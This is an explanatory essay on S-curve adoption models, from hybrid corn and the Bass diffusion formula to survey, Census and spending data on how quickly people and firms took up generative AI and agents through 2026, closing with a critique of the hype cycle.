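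He also had to estimate each state's ceiling, and put several well below 100%. In 1980 the economist Robert Dixon checked these estimates against later data and found that farmers in those states had passed the ceilings and planted hybrids on nearly all their corn land.

Adoption has to level off because the number of possible users is finite. It speeds up at first because people copy others, and each new user is one more person to copy. Adoption can also follow an S-curve without copying if people differ in what it takes for them to adopt. For example, if a tool gets a little cheaper every year and most firms would buy it at a middling price, few will buy it early, many in the middle years and few at the end.

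The sociologist Everett Rogers named the successive groups of adopters in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Innovators are the first 2.5% of adopters, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early and late majority 34% each, and laggards the last 16%. Rogers got these percentages by cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from the average adoption date. They are shares of the people who eventually adopt, so a forecaster can't tell which group is adopting now without knowing how many people eventually will.

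In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing professor, turned copying into a formula and fitted it to sales of household goods such as refrigerators:

new users per year = (p + q·N/M)·(M - N)

N is the number of users so far and M is the number of possible users. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly existing users influence the rest. If p is zero, the formula gives the slope of a logistic function with growth rate q and ceiling M.

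Suppose 40 million people use a product, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4. Its potential market could be office workers (50 million), all workers (100 million) or all adults (200 million).

| Possible users | Share already using it | New users next year | New users the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 80% | 3.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 100 million | 40% | 10.8 million | 11.0 million |
| 200 million | 20% | 16.0 million | 19.0 million |

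A product with 40 million users could be nearly finished spreading, spreading at its peak rate, or still speeding up, depending on who counts as a possible user.

### Chatbot users

By early 2026, ChatGPT was adding about 20 million weekly users a month, down from 50 million in 2025. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that ChatGPT passed 1 billion in August and that OpenAI was citing "our collective 1.2B weekly users" by late September. Adding 200 million users in under two months would be a sharp acceleration, but "collective" may mean that OpenAI had started counting users of its other products.

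ChatGPT's growth has slowed partly because people are turning to rivals. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, attributes the slowdown to competition from Gemini and Claude and to users' complaints about GPT-5. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users to 157 million in the year to August 2026. Adding up the apps' users would count many people twice, so surveys are a better guide to the total number of users.

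Surveys show no slowdown in the United States. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In each of the last four quarters, the share was 9.6 to 9.9 percentage points higher than a year earlier. If the ceiling were 70%, a logistic curve fitted to the first of those yearly gains would have reached only about 60% by the second quarter of 2026. Survey error could explain a difference of two points, so a 70% ceiling is unlikely but not impossible.

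Growth in AI use for work may be slowing slightly. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows use reaching 45.2% of employed adults, with gains of 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 points in the last three quarters. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* shows a gain of 3.5 points in the latest quarter, the largest in a year. A few quarters of unadjusted survey data are too little to establish either the slowdown at work or the faster growth outside it.

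### Use by firms

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Its *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* reports the share for 2023, and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group notes that it had reached about 10% by September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the reported share of manufacturers using AI more than doubled between the old and new series, so the two can't be joined into one curve.

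Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census figures, shows growth speeding up under the new question:

| Two weeks ending | Share of US firms using AI | Average gain per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% | 0.4 points |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | 1.0 point |

Firms had expected less. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months. The bureau then changed the question again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, but that pause does not show a plateau.

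Commentators have already announced two plateaus too early. In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) based its claim on customer payments recorded by Ramp, a corporate-card company. But by October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's business customers were paying for AI, up a full percentage point in a month (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use by firms with at least 250 employees appeared to be falling. Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Under a new survey question, the share of these firms using AI had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

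Use of one supplier's AI can level off while total use rises. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) finds that the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, while the share paying Anthropic has risen above it.

As in the Bass example, the estimate depends heavily on the population chosen. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of the survey's respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

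Surveys of executives provide the best evidence that a ceiling is near. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four rich countries were already using AI. In a later round covering seven countries, reported in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to start using any AI within three years. Executives may be as cautious in their forecasts as the firms in the Census survey were. But if they are right, most further growth must come from heavier use at firms that already have AI.

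### How often people use it

The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, its earlier reports on late 2025 and February 2026, and two articles by Gallup researcher Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
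|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | little changed | 26% | 12% |
| February 2026 | about 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Growth in the first column is clearly slowing. The figure rose by 12 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but by 8 in the year to August 2026. Growth in weekly and daily use slowed less, so a growing share of users use AI regularly. Daily users made up a fifth of all users at work in the second quarter of 2025 and nearly a third by August 2026.

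Surveys disagree about whether the use of generative AI for work is growing. The Stanford lab notes that Hartley and colleagues found a decrease, while Gallup found an increase, as did Bick and colleagues.

People could still use AI much more heavily. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

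Spending is a poor measure of AI use because prices are falling. Kharazian reports that spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October 2026, while the average price of a token fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, the customers used about 29% more tokens.

### Whether agents have their own curve

If agents are a separate product, their adoption could be at an earlier stage than that of chatbots. Kemp reports that 16% of employees who use AI at work use it for coding assistance, and the same share use it for automation. That is about 8% of all employees in each case, compared with 52% who use AI at work for any purpose. These low shares fit a second curve that is still at an early stage, but one survey can't show a curve's shape, and not all coding assistance involves agents.

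Ramp's spending data may show the start of one. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. But Kharazian thinks these teams may be using models for customer service chatbots, which aren't necessarily agents. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%, but their spending had fallen from its summer peak.

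*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) looks for agents that work around the clock. Such agents should use about as many tokens on a Sunday as on any other day, or 14% of the weekly total. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card payments. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

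That is good evidence against fully autonomous "software factories", at least among Ramp's customers, but weak evidence against agents in general, because agents that engineers start and check during working hours also follow the working week. The falling Sunday share may also reflect a change in customers, if the early heavy users were start-ups whose staff worked weekends.

### What use can show about ability

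Hybrid corn shows how use can level off while a technology improves. By about 1960, American farmers were planting hybrids on nearly all their corn land. The average yield still rose from about 55 bushels an acre then to 177 in 2023. Fertiliser and machinery account for part of the increase, but breeders also kept producing better hybrids, which farmers bought in place of the old ones.

Use of text messaging, by contrast, grew while the service barely changed. The standard allowed 160 characters when an engineer sent the first message in 1992, and it still did in 2010. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that the number of messages sent worldwide rose from 1.8 trillion in 2007 to 6.1 trillion in 2010. Mobile phones had spread, many price plans included unlimited texts, and people had more friends who would text back.

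Something similar may be happening with AI. Between February and August 2026, the top rating on Arena rose by only about 4 points, but the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22%. Better answers in chat can hardly explain that increase. Firms may have been starting to use models that were already good enough for them, or responding to better coding agents.

Ability does affect adoption, mainly by changing the number of possible users, M. If a model can reliably prepare accounts, every accountant becomes a possible user, and growth that had levelled off can start again. But slower growth in adoption doesn't show that ability has levelled off. It could mean that M has stopped rising, or only that most possible users have already adopted AI.

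A fall in use among people who had already adopted AI, and who hadn't switched to a rival product, would be more informative. So would a long stall in the use of AI for particular tasks that many workers had tried to give it. Even these would show only that the models weren't useful enough for those people, and the cause could be price, company rules, dissatisfaction or limited ability.

### The hype cycle

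People often confuse the S-curve with the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. The hype cycle describes expectations, which shoot up after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then partly recover. Mainstream adoption takes off in the last stage, the "plateau of productivity", so the term means almost the opposite of a plateau in use.

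An adoption curve shows the number of users, so anyone can check it against later counts. The hype cycle is harder to test, because Gartner's analysts place technologies on it by judgement and its vertical axis has no unit. The evidence that technologies follow the cycle is poor. The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards and also found that few technologies passed through the stages in order.

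Gartner put generative AI in its "trough of disillusionment" in 2025, the year GPT-5 was met with disappointment. The share of American adults using generative AI still rose by almost 10 percentage points that year, and by about the same amount between spring 2025 and spring 2026.
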